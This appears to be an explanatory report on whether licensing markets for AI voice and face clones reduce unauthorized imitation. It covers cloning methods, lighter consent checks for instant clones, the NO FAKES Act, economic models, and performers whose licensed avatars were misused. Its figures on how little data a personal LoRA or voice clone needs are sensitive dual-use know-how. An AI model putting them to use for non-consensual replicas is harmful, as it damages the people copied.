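# Do consent-based likeness licensing markets reduce unauthorized AI imitation?

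## How voices and faces are cloned, licensed and copied without permission

A likeness is a person's recognizable voice, face or body. Generative AI can copy a likeness from recordings or photographs and produce speech, images or video in which the person never took part. As this copying became cheap, actors, voice artists, musicians and the estates of dead celebrities began to license likenesses through online marketplaces, union contracts and individual deals. In a consent-based licence, the person or estate permits stated uses of an AI copy, usually for pay. Unauthorized imitation means making or using such a copy without permission from the person or whoever holds the rights.

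People disagree about how licensing affects unauthorized copying. Licensing may reduce it by attracting customers who would otherwise have copied without permission, or increase it by making the copying of people seem normal. The two may also serve such different purposes that neither affects the other much.

### From recordings and photographs to a clone

A text-to-speech system usually works in two steps. An acoustic model predicts the features of the sound from the letters or phonemes of a text, and a vocoder turns those features into a waveform. An ordinary system speaks in a generic voice. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang explain in *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of the harms of speech generators, that voice cloning adds a sample of somebody's speech as a second input, and the system reads the text in that person's voice.

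Companies sell two kinds of voice clone, made from the sample in different ways. For an instant clone, the model uses the sample while it generates speech, and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change. ElevenLabs, which sells both kinds, explains in *Voice cloning* that an instant clone is ready at once, but a voice copied from calm narration may sound wrong when the text calls for strong emotion. A professional clone takes longer because the company fine-tunes the model, changing its weights by training it further on the one voice. ElevenLabs' help page, also titled *Voice cloning*, recommends one or two minutes of audio for an instant clone but accepts as little as ten seconds. For a professional clone, it recommends 30 minutes to three hours of audio, and training generally takes three to six hours. ElevenLabs describes its own professional clones as virtually indistinguishable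 from the original. Kits AI's *How is Instant Voice Cloning different from Professional Voice Cloning* makes the same distinction, giving 15 to 30 seconds as the sample length for an instant clone and warning that it may not sound exactly like the source.

The two products also differ in how closely the seller checks consent. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* describes the procedure at ElevenLabs. A customer who wants a professional clone records short passages, which the company compares with the longer recordings. A customer who wants an instant clone confirms that they have the right and the consent to copy the voice. The method that needs less recorded speech therefore has the lighter check, and it is easy to find a minute of clear speech from anyone who has given an interview or posted a video.

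Academic work shows that the quality gap between voices cloned from hours of audio and those cloned from a single clip is closing. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) compared fine-tuning on one to three hours of a speaker's audio with cloning from one clip. Two older models struggled to match a voice from one clip, but newer designs did far better. By November 2026 researchers had moved on to subtler faults, such as the tendency of clones made from a short sample to copy its mood along with the voice. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a training method that keeps the speaker's identity while fitting the delivery to the text.

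Faces are cloned in much the same way as voices. *Inject Where It Matters* (2026) distinguishes methods that fine-tune an image model on one person from methods that extract features from a reference picture and feed them into an unchanged model. Fine-tuning typically needs three to five pictures and preserves identity better but takes longer, according to *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025). Hobbyists mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added numbers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that 20 images, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory were enough to make a LoRA of a particular person.

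Whether a clone can be shut down depends on where it is stored. ElevenLabs keeps its customers' clones on its own service and does not let them export the files, so it can disable a clone. A LoRA is a file that anyone can download, share and run on their own computer, so nobody can recall every copy.

### Replicas, synthetic performers and soundalikes

A digital replica is an AI-generated copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Yan Ren, a researcher at Singapore Management University, made a simple one in November 2026 by giving ChatGPT's image generator a photograph of their own face and asking for a photorealistic portrait. Industry and law often use the term more broadly. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the US screen actors' union, uses it for any replica of a voice or likeness made with digital technology. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes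 to Protect Video Games* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, applies it to digital versions of actors such as Keanu Reeves in video games.

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated performer that copies no particular person, such as a presenter in a skincare advertisement whose face an image model invented. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the union's 2026 agreement with the film studios uses the term in this sense. Under the agreement, a producer who wants a synthetic performer must show that it adds significant value even over a digital replica of a union member, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

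A soundalike is a voice that resembles a known person's but isn't made from recordings of that person. In the standard example, Ford and its advertising agency hired a backup singer to imitate Bette Midler, and a federal appeals court held in 1988 that they had appropriated her identity.

AI systems can mistake a replica of a real person for a synthetic performer, who isn't real and so has no permission to give. In *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), Ren told five AI systems that any use of a real person's likeness needed a valid authorization, then gave them requests for which no licence existed. When the systems had no record of where the image came from, they made no wrongful approvals in 29 runs. When Ren added such a record, they approved the use in 5 of 30 runs. All five errors involved an AI-generated portrait that the record described as AI-made, so some systems had in effect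 treated a replica as a synthetic performer. The pilot used only one person's face, so it shows that this mistake happens but not how often.

It is harder to decide whether a clone of a little-known voice counts as a digital replica. Hutiri and colleagues describe companies that took voice actors' recordings for their general qualities, such as "a female voice with a North American accent", and did not care who was speaking. Listeners may never recognize the speaker, but the actor and the actor's former clients can, which is reason enough to count the clone as a digital replica.

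### What a licence fixes, and who is party to it

A licence first sets out how a likeness may be used. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) lists the medium, territory, product category and duration as the usual limits in advertising. An actor might let a publisher use a clone of their voice for one series of English-language audiobooks for three years. Using the clone in a car advertisement, or in a new audiobook in the fourth year, would then be unauthorized.

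A licence also sets a price, which may be a single fee or a payment for each use, and says who approves the result. Some people want to read every script before their replica speaks it, while others agree in advance to anything within certain categories. The licence usually also says whether the person can withdraw permission early and what then happens to finished work. Ren argues that permission should work as a continuing control, with each use checked against the agreed scope, each payment matched to a record of use, and requests blocked once the person withdraws.

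Older contracts often did none of this. Some of the voice actors in the study by Hutiri and colleagues had signed agreements allowing unlimited AI use of their voices, but they did so long before current systems existed, in years such as 2005 and 2016, or without understanding what the agreements would later allow. A signed contract is therefore weak evidence of meaningful consent.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* is a bill that would create a national right over digital replicas and set minimum terms for licensing them. A licence from a living adult would have to be written and signed, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and last no more than ten years. Union contracts that address digital replicas would be exempt from these requirements. Work made under a valid licence could stay in circulation after the licence expired. The bill has not become law. Senator Ted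 Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, 2026, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

People in the United States currently license mostly their right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. A federal appeals court gave the right its name in 1953, in a dispute over photographs of baseball players. It is still almost entirely a matter of state law, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes, so it varies by state. Rijo cites a count of 35 states that recognized it as of 2020. Protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California and potentially forever in Tennessee. A person who sues must typically show that somebody used their identity without consent, for commercial advantage, and that this caused harm. The test works well for advertisements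 but much less well for anonymous jokes or sexual images passed around a school.

Several parties stand between the person copied and the public. An agent may negotiate for the person, and an estate takes over the rights after the person dies. A union bargains for minimum terms that bind studios or advertisers. The cloning company builds the model, and some cloning companies also run the marketplace where buyers such as advertisers, game studios and publishers pay to use it. Platforms such as video sites and model libraries host the results, along with any unauthorized copies their users upload. Many platforms use notice and takedown, which means they remove unauthorized copies after the person affected complains.

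### Five kinds of unauthorized imitation

Hutiri and colleagues collected 35 reported incidents involving speech generators from 2019 to 2023 and sorted them partly by motive. The motives included profit, entertainment, fraud and influencing elections. Unauthorized imitation falls into five broad kinds when images are included along with voices.

Commercial use means using a replica to sell or make something, as when a company sells a synthetic voice built from an actor's old recordings. Fan and parody work copies a person for amusement, tribute or comment, often for no money. A typical example is a home-made song in a famous singer's voice. Some of this work needs no permission, and the Senate bill would exempt parody, satire and criticism that serve the public interest.

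In fraud, somebody uses the copy to deceive others for gain. In two of the 35 incidents, journalists cloned their own voices to show that a thief could use the same method against voice checks at banks and tax offices. Political deception falsely shows a public figure saying or doing something, and the people responsible in the cases that Hutiri and colleagues describe were anonymous. The fifth kind is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 downloadable models of identifiable people in detail and found that 96% depicted women, with no indication that any of the subjects had agreed.

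Some harmful synthetic speech falls outside all five. For example, an anonymous caller who uses an invented voice to report a false bomb threat imitates no particular person, so no likeness licence could apply.

### What it means to reduce imitation

Whether licensing reduces unauthorized imitation depends on two rates. The displacement rate, *d*, is the number of unauthorized uses avoided for each licensed use sold. The spillover rate, *s*, is the number of extra unauthorized uses brought about for each licensed use sold. If sellers license *L* uses, then

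change in unauthorized uses = *L* × (*s* − *d*).

The total falls only when *d* is greater than *s*.

Suppose, using figures chosen only to show the arithmetic, that a group of actors suffers 10,000 unauthorized uses a year and then sells 1,000 licences. Of the buyers, 300 would otherwise have made one unauthorized copy each, so *d* is 0.3. The other 700 would have hired a human, bought a generic voice or dropped the project. The licensed clones also lead other people to make 100 additional unauthorized copies, so *s* is 0.1. The change is 1,000 × (0.1 − 0.3), or 200 fewer unauthorized uses, which leaves 9,800. If *s* were 0.5, the same sales would add 200 unauthorized uses.

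A fall in the total can still leave people worse off. If the 300 avoided uses were unpaid advertisements and the 100 new ones were sexual images, most people would not call that an improvement. Both rates average very different kinds of copying, so it makes sense to examine each kind separately.

The formula also compares the same year with and without licences, whereas raw counts show only the change from one year to the next. For example, a better image model might appear just as the 1,000 licences go on sale and, without them, double unauthorized uses to 20,000. With *d* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.1, the year's total with the licences would be 19,800. An observer who saw copying nearly double in the first year of licensing might conclude that licensing had failed, although it had prevented 200 uses.

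Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Creation of these models sped up after Flux, a new open image model, was released in August 2024. A technical change that large could hide any effect of licensing, whether licensing raises or lowers the number of models. The count also excludes models that circulate privately, and it does not measure how many images people make with each model. A fall in the count would be equally hard to interpret, because a large host can delete thousands of models in a day for reasons unrelated to licensing. Better evidence would come from following similar performers over the same months and comparing those who license their likeness with those who do not.

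## The case that licensing reduces unauthorized imitation

Those who expect licensing to reduce unauthorized imitation believe the displacement rate is high, meaning that many people who buy a licence would otherwise have copied without one. Marketplace companies argue that people copy because permission is slow or impossible to get, so they will buy a licence if that is easy. Talent agents, unions and the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act argue that few people will pay for permission while they can safely ignore a refusal.

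### An easy legal offer

Suppose a small games studio wants a certain actor's voice for a minor character. It has to find the actor's agent, explain the project, agree on a fee and wait for approval, and the agent may never answer such a small request. Cloning the voice from an interview takes minutes. A studio that might gladly have paid therefore copies the voice because it couldn't get a license. A marketplace that posts prices and terms in advance removes that reason for copying.

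According to ElevenLabs, people who upload a professional clone of their voice to its Voice Library choose the permitted uses, a price tier and a notice period of up to two years for withdrawing the voice. Every voice comes with a commercial licence, so customers can search what the company calls an "instant casting library" by language, accent or age and start generating speech without negotiating individual deals. The company puts the cost of a full-length audiobook at under $100 in credits, while one producer on the platform had faced bills of $3,000 or more per title. Customers can also upload a recording and search for voices that resemble it, so someone who could clone the voice in the recording may instead find a similar one whose owner has agreed.

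Famous voices take longer to license. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* describes ElevenLabs's Iconic Marketplace, which offers the voices of Michael Caine, Mark Twain, Thomas Edison and others. A brand submits a request stating the format, audience and intended use. ElevenLabs passes it to the rights holder, who must approve the project and sign terms before anyone generates audio. The buyer no longer has to find the right estate or agent, but still has to wait for an answer, and the rights holder may refuse. ElevenLabs says the marketplace solves "a key ethical challenge in AI-driven media creation".

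Sales on these marketplaces are growing. ElevenLabs reports that total payouts to voice owners doubled in six months, but payouts don't measure what customers would have done otherwise. The company's success stories feature a radio host in Idaho who had no staff to voice his station's promos and a novelist who could not afford a narrator. Neither story involves anyone giving up unauthorized copying. The licensed voices made new work possible or did work that a human might have done, and sales of that kind can grow quickly while replacing almost no unauthorized imitation.

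PYMNTS also objects that consent protects only the people who take part. A contract with Caine doesn't stop a thief from cloning a company executive's voice to authorize a wire transfer.

### A refusal that counts

An actor can charge for a clone only if buyers can't get one without paying the actor. If they can make the same clone for almost nothing and face no consequences, they have little reason to pay for a licence.

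In a *New York Times* opinion essay on November 21, 2026, Bryan Lourd, chief executive of the talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA), called for federal protection against unauthorized AI replicas and argued that existing principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). He wanted this protection for everyday creators as well as performers. Copyright is a useful comparison because its licenses depend on the owner's power to refuse. A film studio pays for a song because using it without permission could bring a lawsuit and stop the film's release.

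Lourd's essay appeared seven weeks after Senator Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced the bill unanimously in June, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. CAA has a commercial interest in the outcome, since an agency earns more when its clients can charge for their likenesses. In July, CAA also called on Meta to protect likenesses better in its new image generator, Muse, according to Ray (2026) in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*.

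SAG-AFTRA puts more weight on how fast a fake does harm. Its president, Sean Astin, told Congress in July that deepfakes damage people quickly because the public has no duty to investigate and people "just keep scrolling" (Weisberger, 2026, *Sean Astin tells Congress AI should not get to steal your face*). If Astin is right, removing a fake after a complaint comes too late to prevent much of the harm, so the law has to discourage people from making fakes. The union's open letter supporting the bill drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*).

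*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers and predators a "free pass" to exploit a person's voice or face. Representative Maria Salazar criticized bad actors who profit quickly and easily from other people's creativity. Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO, the US federation of unions, said the bill would discourage unauthorized replicas by holding liable both the people who produce them and the platforms that knowingly host them.

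Licensing might have prevented only one of the sponsors' two main examples. The first is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd that gained hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. Its maker might have bought a licence if the two stars had been willing to sell one. The second is a fake recording of a Baltimore school principal making racist remarks, which led police to arrest the school's athletic director. No principal would license that recording, so only the threat of punishment could have prevented it. The sponsors speak of control and liability, and none predicts that licensed replicas will replace unlicensed ones. Kerpen (2026) comes closer to a market argument in *Do you still own yourself in the A.I. era?*, warning that without clear ownership AI tools can flood the market with "counterfeit replicas".

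A clearer right could also help buyers who want to obey the law. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* argues that without a uniform federal right, compliance is uncertain and enforcement has gaps. A national advertiser facing dozens of state laws may not know whether it needs permission, or from whom. Platforms have a similar problem, because licensed and unlicensed replicas can look identical. When YouTube backed an earlier version of the bill in 2025, it argued that notices from the people depicted would let platforms tell authorized replicas from harmful fakes.

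Performers are also looking for other ways to enforce a refusal. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman reports that Lionel Richie applied in June 2026 to register four snippets of his singing as US trademarks, after Taylor Swift and Matthew McConaughey tried similar strategies. In Britain, the performers' union Equity organized an open letter asking the government for "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorized replicas of themselves. Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet signed it, along with more than 5,000 Equity members by the union's count, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

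Luke Arrigoni, who runs the likeness-protection company Loti AI, expects the next phase to bring royalties as well as takedowns, but he also says that "we need much better controls" (Cullins, 2026, *Identity Is the New Piracy. Will You Get Paid For Your Likeness?*).

### The buyer's choice

A simple model of one buyer shows how convenience and enforcement work together. The buyer can license a replica, copy without permission or do neither. Let *V* be what the licensed replica is worth to the buyer, *P* the price of the licence and *T* the transaction cost, meaning the time and trouble of getting permission. Let *W* be what an unlicensed copy is worth, *C* the cost of making it, *q* the chance of getting caught and having to pay, and *F* the penalty. The buyer takes the licence when

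*V* − *P* − *T* > 0 and *V* − *P* − *T* > *W* − *C* − (*q* × *F*).

The first condition makes the licence better than doing nothing, and the second makes it better than copying. The expected penalty is *q* × *F*, so a 10% chance of paying 50,000 counts as a cost of 5,000.

As an illustration, suppose an advertisement is worth 20,000 to an advertiser whether it uses an actor's licensed voice or an unlicensed clone. A licence costs 8,000, and the delay in getting it costs another 2,000, which leaves a gain of 10,000. A clone costs 100 to make, and the advertiser pays a penalty of 50,000 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, the expected gain from copying is 19,900 minus 50,000 × *q*. The two gains are equal when *q* is 9,900 ÷ 50,000, or 19.8%. If *q* is higher than that, the advertiser does better to buy the licence.

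Changing one assumption at a time moves this threshold a long way.

| Assumption | The licence is the better choice once the chance of getting caught passes |
| --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 19.8% |
| No delay | 15.8% |
| Licence price of 4,000 | 11.8% |
| Unlicensed version worth only 12,000 | 3.8% |
| Copier able to pay only 10,000 | 99% |

The second and third rows show that if marketplace companies make a licence cheaper or quicker to get, the advertiser will buy it even when the risk of getting caught without one is lower. There still has to be some risk, however. If nobody ever enforced the actor's rights and the two versions were equally good, the advertiser would buy a licence only if the price and the delay together cost less than 100.

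The fourth row is more encouraging for the marketplaces. An unlicensed version may be worth less to the advertiser because it sounds worse or because the advertiser can't announce that the actor took part. If its value fell below 10,100, the advertiser would choose the licence even with no chance of getting caught. An easy legal offer can therefore succeed without enforcement when the licence includes something a copier can't produce, such as studio recordings or the actor's public endorsement.

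The last row shows why penalties work poorly against people with little money. A court may order such a copier to pay 50,000 but can collect only 10,000, so the expected penalty never exceeds 10,000. Even if punishment were certain, the copier would still make a profit of 9,900, only slightly less than the 10,000 gain from the licence.

In the model's starting example, selling the advertiser a licence prevents a copy only when the chance of getting caught is between 19.8% and 39.8%. Below that range the advertiser copies anyway, and above it the advertiser would not have copied even with no licence on offer. Halving the licence price to 4,000 widens the range to between 11.8% and 39.8%.

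A fan who wants a clip of a favourite singer saying happy birthday, and values it at 5, won't buy a licence, because filling in the form alone may be more trouble than the clip is worth. The fan will make the clip with a free tool or give up the idea. Strict enforcement could push the fan towards giving up, but then the threat of enforcement, not the licence, would have prevented the unauthorized clip.

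Advertisers and studios face pressure to license that the model leaves out. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (James Gibson, 2007), a study of why people pay for permission they may not need, describes how film insurers and distributors insist on documented permission. A typical application for insurance against legal claims required written releases for all names, faces and likenesses, even in fictional stories. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licensing fees before a distributor would accept it. If a distributor refuses unlicensed material, an unlicensed replica is nearly worthless to the producer, however small the chance of a lawsuit. This pressure does not apply to someone who posts a clip from an anonymous account, because they need no insurer or distributor.

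### How sales could strengthen enforcement

Licences may also make unlicensed copying riskier by giving courts evidence of what a likeness is worth. An actor who has sold ten replicas at 8,000 each can use those contracts as evidence of how much money they lost to an unlicensed one, which an actor who has never sold a replica may struggle to prove.

Proof of the market price would not deter much by itself, however. If a court made the advertiser pay only the 8,000 fee it had avoided, copying would cost 8,100 even if the advertiser were always caught, compared with 10,000 for the licence and its delay. With a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 49,500, about six times the fee, before the licence became cheaper.

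If courts set penalties in proportion to licence fees, a marketplace that lowers fees could also reduce the penalties that push advertisers to buy licences. In the starting example, the penalty is 6.25 times the licence fee. If courts kept to that ratio, halving the fee to 4,000 would also halve the penalty to 25,000. The advertiser would then buy a licence only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 23.6%, instead of the 11.8% in the table.

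Gibson's article describes another way licensing could strengthen enforcement. Through what he calls rights accretion, customs of paying for permission gradually become legal rights to demand payment. In his main example, from copyright, a filmmaker in the first year wants to use a small part of somebody's work and has an 80% chance of winning under fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Losing could bring a court order halting the film and damages far above the licence fee, so the filmmaker pays. Others in the same position also pay, and by the third year a licensing market exists. Courts deciding on fair use give great weight to whether a use harms the owner's market, so in the fourth year the chance of winning without a licence has dropped to about 20%, although no legislature has changed the law. Cautious people then begin to license other uses that once seemed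 perfectly safe but now look doubtful.

Audience expectations can expand trademark rights. Television producers often license a logo or blur it, and Gibson's companion essay *Accidental Rights* explains that viewers come to assume that any visible logo has its owner's consent. When a producer shows one without permission, viewers wrongly believe the owner approved, and that confusion can make the producer liable.

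Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, considers the theory a particularly good fit for the right of publicity, because that right is vague and depends heavily on which uses the public thinks need a licence. Neither of Gibson's articles deals with AI replicas, but the theory is easy to extend to them. As more stars license their voices, more listeners who hear a familiar voice in an advertisement will assume that the star agreed and was paid. An unlicensed clone would then mislead more people, and the star would find it easier to convince a court that the advertisement implied an endorsement. In the model, both the chance of having to pay and the likely penalty would rise.

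Rights accretion has drawbacks even for people who want less imitation. It would make some harmless copying unlawful, such as a tribute that nobody previously thought needed permission, without necessarily stopping it. Gibson also warns that a rights holder could offer cheap licences to establish a market, then raise the fees once copying without a licence had become risky. The higher fees would push some buyers back to unlicensed copying.

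### The circularity objection

Critics object that this reasoning is circular. A use harms the owner's licensing market only if the owner was entitled to charge for it, which is what the court has to decide. Suppose a documentary maker clones a dead politician's voice to read the politician's letters, and the estate sues for 8,000 because other filmmakers paid that much. Those filmmakers may have paid only to avoid a dispute, or they may have wanted something besides legal permission. Gibson notes that filmmakers who portray real events sometimes make deals with the people involved to get information or help with publicity. So although the estate was able to collect fees, the payments can't establish that the law required them.

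Some judges have recognized that selling licences for a use doesn't prove that the use requires one. When publishers won a case against a copy shop that made course packs for students, a dissenting judge argued that if the publishers had no right to many of their fees, the court should not use that income to justify more fees. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners cannot gain control of fair uses such as parody and news reporting just by selling licences for them. A similar rule for likenesses would protect a comedian who imitates a politician without a licence, even if other comedians had begun to pay for one.

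Users of copyrighted work can also resist the growth of rights without going to court. Gibson first thought they would find it almost impossible to agree to stop buying licences they didn't need. He later admitted he was wrong, because documentary filmmakers had published a code of fair practice in 2005 and persuaded their insurers to accept it. Other scholars argue that fair use is more predictable than Gibson supposed, which would leave less reason to buy a licence out of caution. Gibson replies that he still advises consulting clients to pay for a licence, even when he is fairly confident they would win in court.

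The circularity objection is strongest where the law is unclear, as with documentaries, tributes and satire. It matters much less for an advertisement in which a cloned actor praises a product. The right of publicity already covers commercial endorsements in many states, so the actor doesn't need to prove that such uses are customarily paid for. A federal statute would avoid much of the circularity by creating the right first and letting the market follow, the order Lourd and the unions prefer.

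A licensing custom also needs some fear of punishment to get started. In Gibson's example, the filmmaker buys the first licence to avoid a lawsuit. Gibson expects rights accretion to be strongest where copying is easy to notice and the copier has money, high upfront costs and a chain of distributors to satisfy. He expects it to be weak where copying is private or inconspicuous, and artists who distribute cheap work online are the least likely to buy licences they may not need. Rights accretion would therefore put the most added pressure on film studios and advertisers, which already have the most to lose from a lawsuit, and very little on anonymous copiers.

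## The case that licensing mainly makes imitation acceptable

Critics of likeness licensing argue that licensed celebrity clones get audiences and advertisers used to imitation, which would mean a high spillover rate, and that licensed clones replace paid human work instead of illicit clones, which would mean a low displacement rate. They also argue that people often sell a clone under pressure or without knowing how buyers will use it, and that a licence protects the cloning company while the person copied bears the damage to their reputation. These last two problems could make licensing unfair without changing how often people are copied without permission.

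### Getting used to clones

The legitimation argument is that people who see licensed clones every day come to regard copying a person as normal. Advertisers then stop hesitating to clone strangers, and viewers stop objecting.

Some advertisers already treat licensed clones as routine. In 2024 TikTok began offering advertisers avatars made from footage of paid actors, which it likened to stock photos, according to 404 Media. The New York Times' *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025) reports that advertisers can choose from more than a dozen avatars by age, gender or ethnicity and set them in a kitchen, bathroom or living room. The chief marketing officer of the clothing company American Eagle made an avatar of himself by talking to a camera for a few minutes. None of these examples involves unauthorized copying, and familiarity with avatars could even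 lead advertisers away from using real people's likenesses. Yaniv Moore, who runs an Israeli advertising technology company that uses the avatars, wondered whether businesses would switch to invented personas to avoid disputes with performers. Union contracts limit the use of such personas.

The effect on audiences could do more harm. If listeners come to assume that every familiar voice in an advertisement is licensed, the star may have a stronger case in court, as in Gibson's theory of rights accretion, but fewer listeners will suspect a fake. In the model of the buyer's choice, both the value of an unlicensed copy and the expected penalty rise. A national advertiser has to consider both, but a swindler whom nobody can find faces no penalty and gets a more convincing fake. If licensing does make imitation more acceptable, it should therefore increase fraud more than unlicensed copying in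 ordinary advertising.

*Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman* (2024), a University of Pennsylvania law professor's testimony to Congress, mentions an AI-generated Taylor Swift promoting Le Creuset cookware. Stars endorsed products long before anyone could license a clone, so many viewers would have believed that advertisement even without licensing. Licensed clones would add to the deception mainly by making a slightly artificial face or voice seem less suspicious. Scott Jacqmein, a Dallas actor who licensed his likeness to TikTok, gets one or two texts a week from acquaintances who think they have seen him in an advertisement, though the voice and gestures seem stilted. A stranger who is used to licensed avatars might notice the same stiffness without becoming suspicious.

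### Sellers with little choice or little information

Some people sell their likeness because they need the money. *They Sold Their Likeness To AI -- And Regretted It*, an AFP article published by NDTV, describes a British actor, Connor Yeates, who was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with the avatar company Synthesia for 4,600 euros. Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, sold the company MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. He said that if he were more successful, he might be able to have "the ethical conversation" with himself.

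Tracy Fetter, an artist and occasional comedian near San Francisco, sold a licence to her likeness because she expected somebody to animate her image sooner or later and wanted to get paid for it first. Technology companies had already taken her paintings and data for years. Marketplace companies hope that licences will replace unauthorized copying, but Fetter, though she agreed freely, didn't believe that refusing would protect her from it.

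Actors take most jobs for money, so financial need alone doesn't make their consent meaningless. A talent agency director told The New York Times that actors without an agent often earn $300 to $1,000 for a commercial, and Jacqmein received $750 and a trip to California. But an actor who films a commercial knows what it advertises, while Jacqmein's avatar can promote almost anything in any language. He and other performers said the agency that recruited them had led them to expect royalties, which they did not get. Most were also surprised to learn that a reference to "third parties" let their avatars appear on other services owned by TikTok's parent company. TikTok said the contracts stated their terms clearly.

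Voice actors describe similar problems in ordinary recording work. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States with 4 to 20 years of experience. In interviews of 40 to 70 minutes, they asked how the actors found work, auditioned, signed contracts and shared recordings, and what they knew about AI cloning. They prepared questions in advance but followed up on whatever else the actors raised, then sorted the answers by theme.

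Discussions of AI and creative work often centre on consent, credit and compensation. The actors described three further risks:

- **Privacy.** A voice identifies its owner, sometimes even to a bank's security system, so a cloned voice can help a thief impersonate the actor. Actors feel especially exposed because so many recordings of them are public.
- **Reputation.** One actor had voiced an anime character that somebody later put into AI-generated pornography. Another heard a television commercial about gender politics in what sounded like her own voice, although she had never recorded it.
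- **Accountability.** Agents, studios and platforms all handle the recordings, so an actor who discovers misuse often can't tell who is responsible.

The interviews also show how people can sign away a voice without realizing it. The man who recorded the original male voice of a large company's voice assistant signed a contract without a lawyer that covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice, and people asked him whether he had made a hotel advertisement in Berlin. Another actor's audiobook contract allowed voice replication in an attachment that the publisher signed and the actor never saw. A third actor's contract prohibited AI use, but the game's developers never saw that clause and synthesized the voice anyway.

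Twenty interviews can't establish how common such problems are. Sharma and colleagues list 16 incidents, but several overlap and a few are fears about the future. Most involve auditions, ordinary recordings or copying without any licence, and none involves a clone that an actor put on a marketplace. The study is therefore stronger evidence against vague contracts than against selling clones openly. With an explicit marketplace licence, the audiobook narrator would at least have known about the cloning.

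### Licensed avatars in scams and propaganda

Journalists have documented several cases in which people sold an avatar and then saw it in an embarrassing or harmful video. The New York Times reported the two TikTok cases in the table, and NDTV carried the other three.

| Person | Fee and term | Later use | Did the terms allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Jacqmein | $750 and a trip, for a year on TikTok | YouTube advertisement for a "male performance" supplement | Apparently not |
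| Unnamed performer | $500, for TikTok | Advertisement for a fibre supplement in which the avatar stated sexual preferences | No reported breach |
| Simon Lee, South Korean actor | Unreported | Videos in which the avatar posed as a surgeon or gynaecologist and promoted dubious cures | His contract kept him from having them removed |
| Adam Coy | $1,000 for one year | Videos in which the avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters | Yes |
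| Connor Yeates | 4,600 euros for three years | Propaganda for the military ruler of Burkina Faso | Synthesia said such videos had slipped past its moderators |

An advertiser had broken the terms of Jacqmein's licence, and YouTube removed the advertisement after Jacqmein complained. Lee had signed a broad contract and could not get his videos removed, although they made him appear to give medical advice. Coy's contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so he had no grounds to object to the predictions of disaster. These cases support the claim that a licence can shield a company, which can point to the signature when a performer complains. Viewers see only the performer's face. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told The New York Times that unhappy performers probably have little legal recourse. Even a careful licence protects a company only against complaints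 from the person who signed it. In *Greene v. Google*, the plaintiff alleges that a licensed actor's voice imitates his own.

The spillover rate, *s*, counts only uses that the terms did not allow. Coy's videos were permitted, so they add nothing to it, although he disliked them. Jacqmein's YouTube advertisement does count, because TikTok lets advertisers share downloaded avatar videos only as advertisements on its own platforms, with the watermarks left in place. The newspaper found several videos that advertisers had used elsewhere without the AI label. Without a licensed avatar, those advertisers would have had no ready-made likeness of Jacqmein to misuse.

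The spillover rate is therefore probably above zero, but we can't tell from these reports how high it is, because nobody has published the number of permitted uses. Ten stray videos would add 0.1 to *s* if advertisers had also made 100 permitted ones, but only 0.001 if they had made 10,000. Journalists also tend to find the people with complaints, and the small company that filmed Jacqmein's avatar helped make about 40 avatars. Most performers, though, probably never see most of the advertisements that use their avatars. Fetter finds it "kind of creepy" to watch her avatar discuss a tree-cutting service but will probably renew her agreement.

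The cases also provide little evidence about whether licensing makes unauthorized imitation seem acceptable. In each one, somebody misused a clone that was already for sale. None involves a person who cloned a stranger because licensed clones had made that seem normal.

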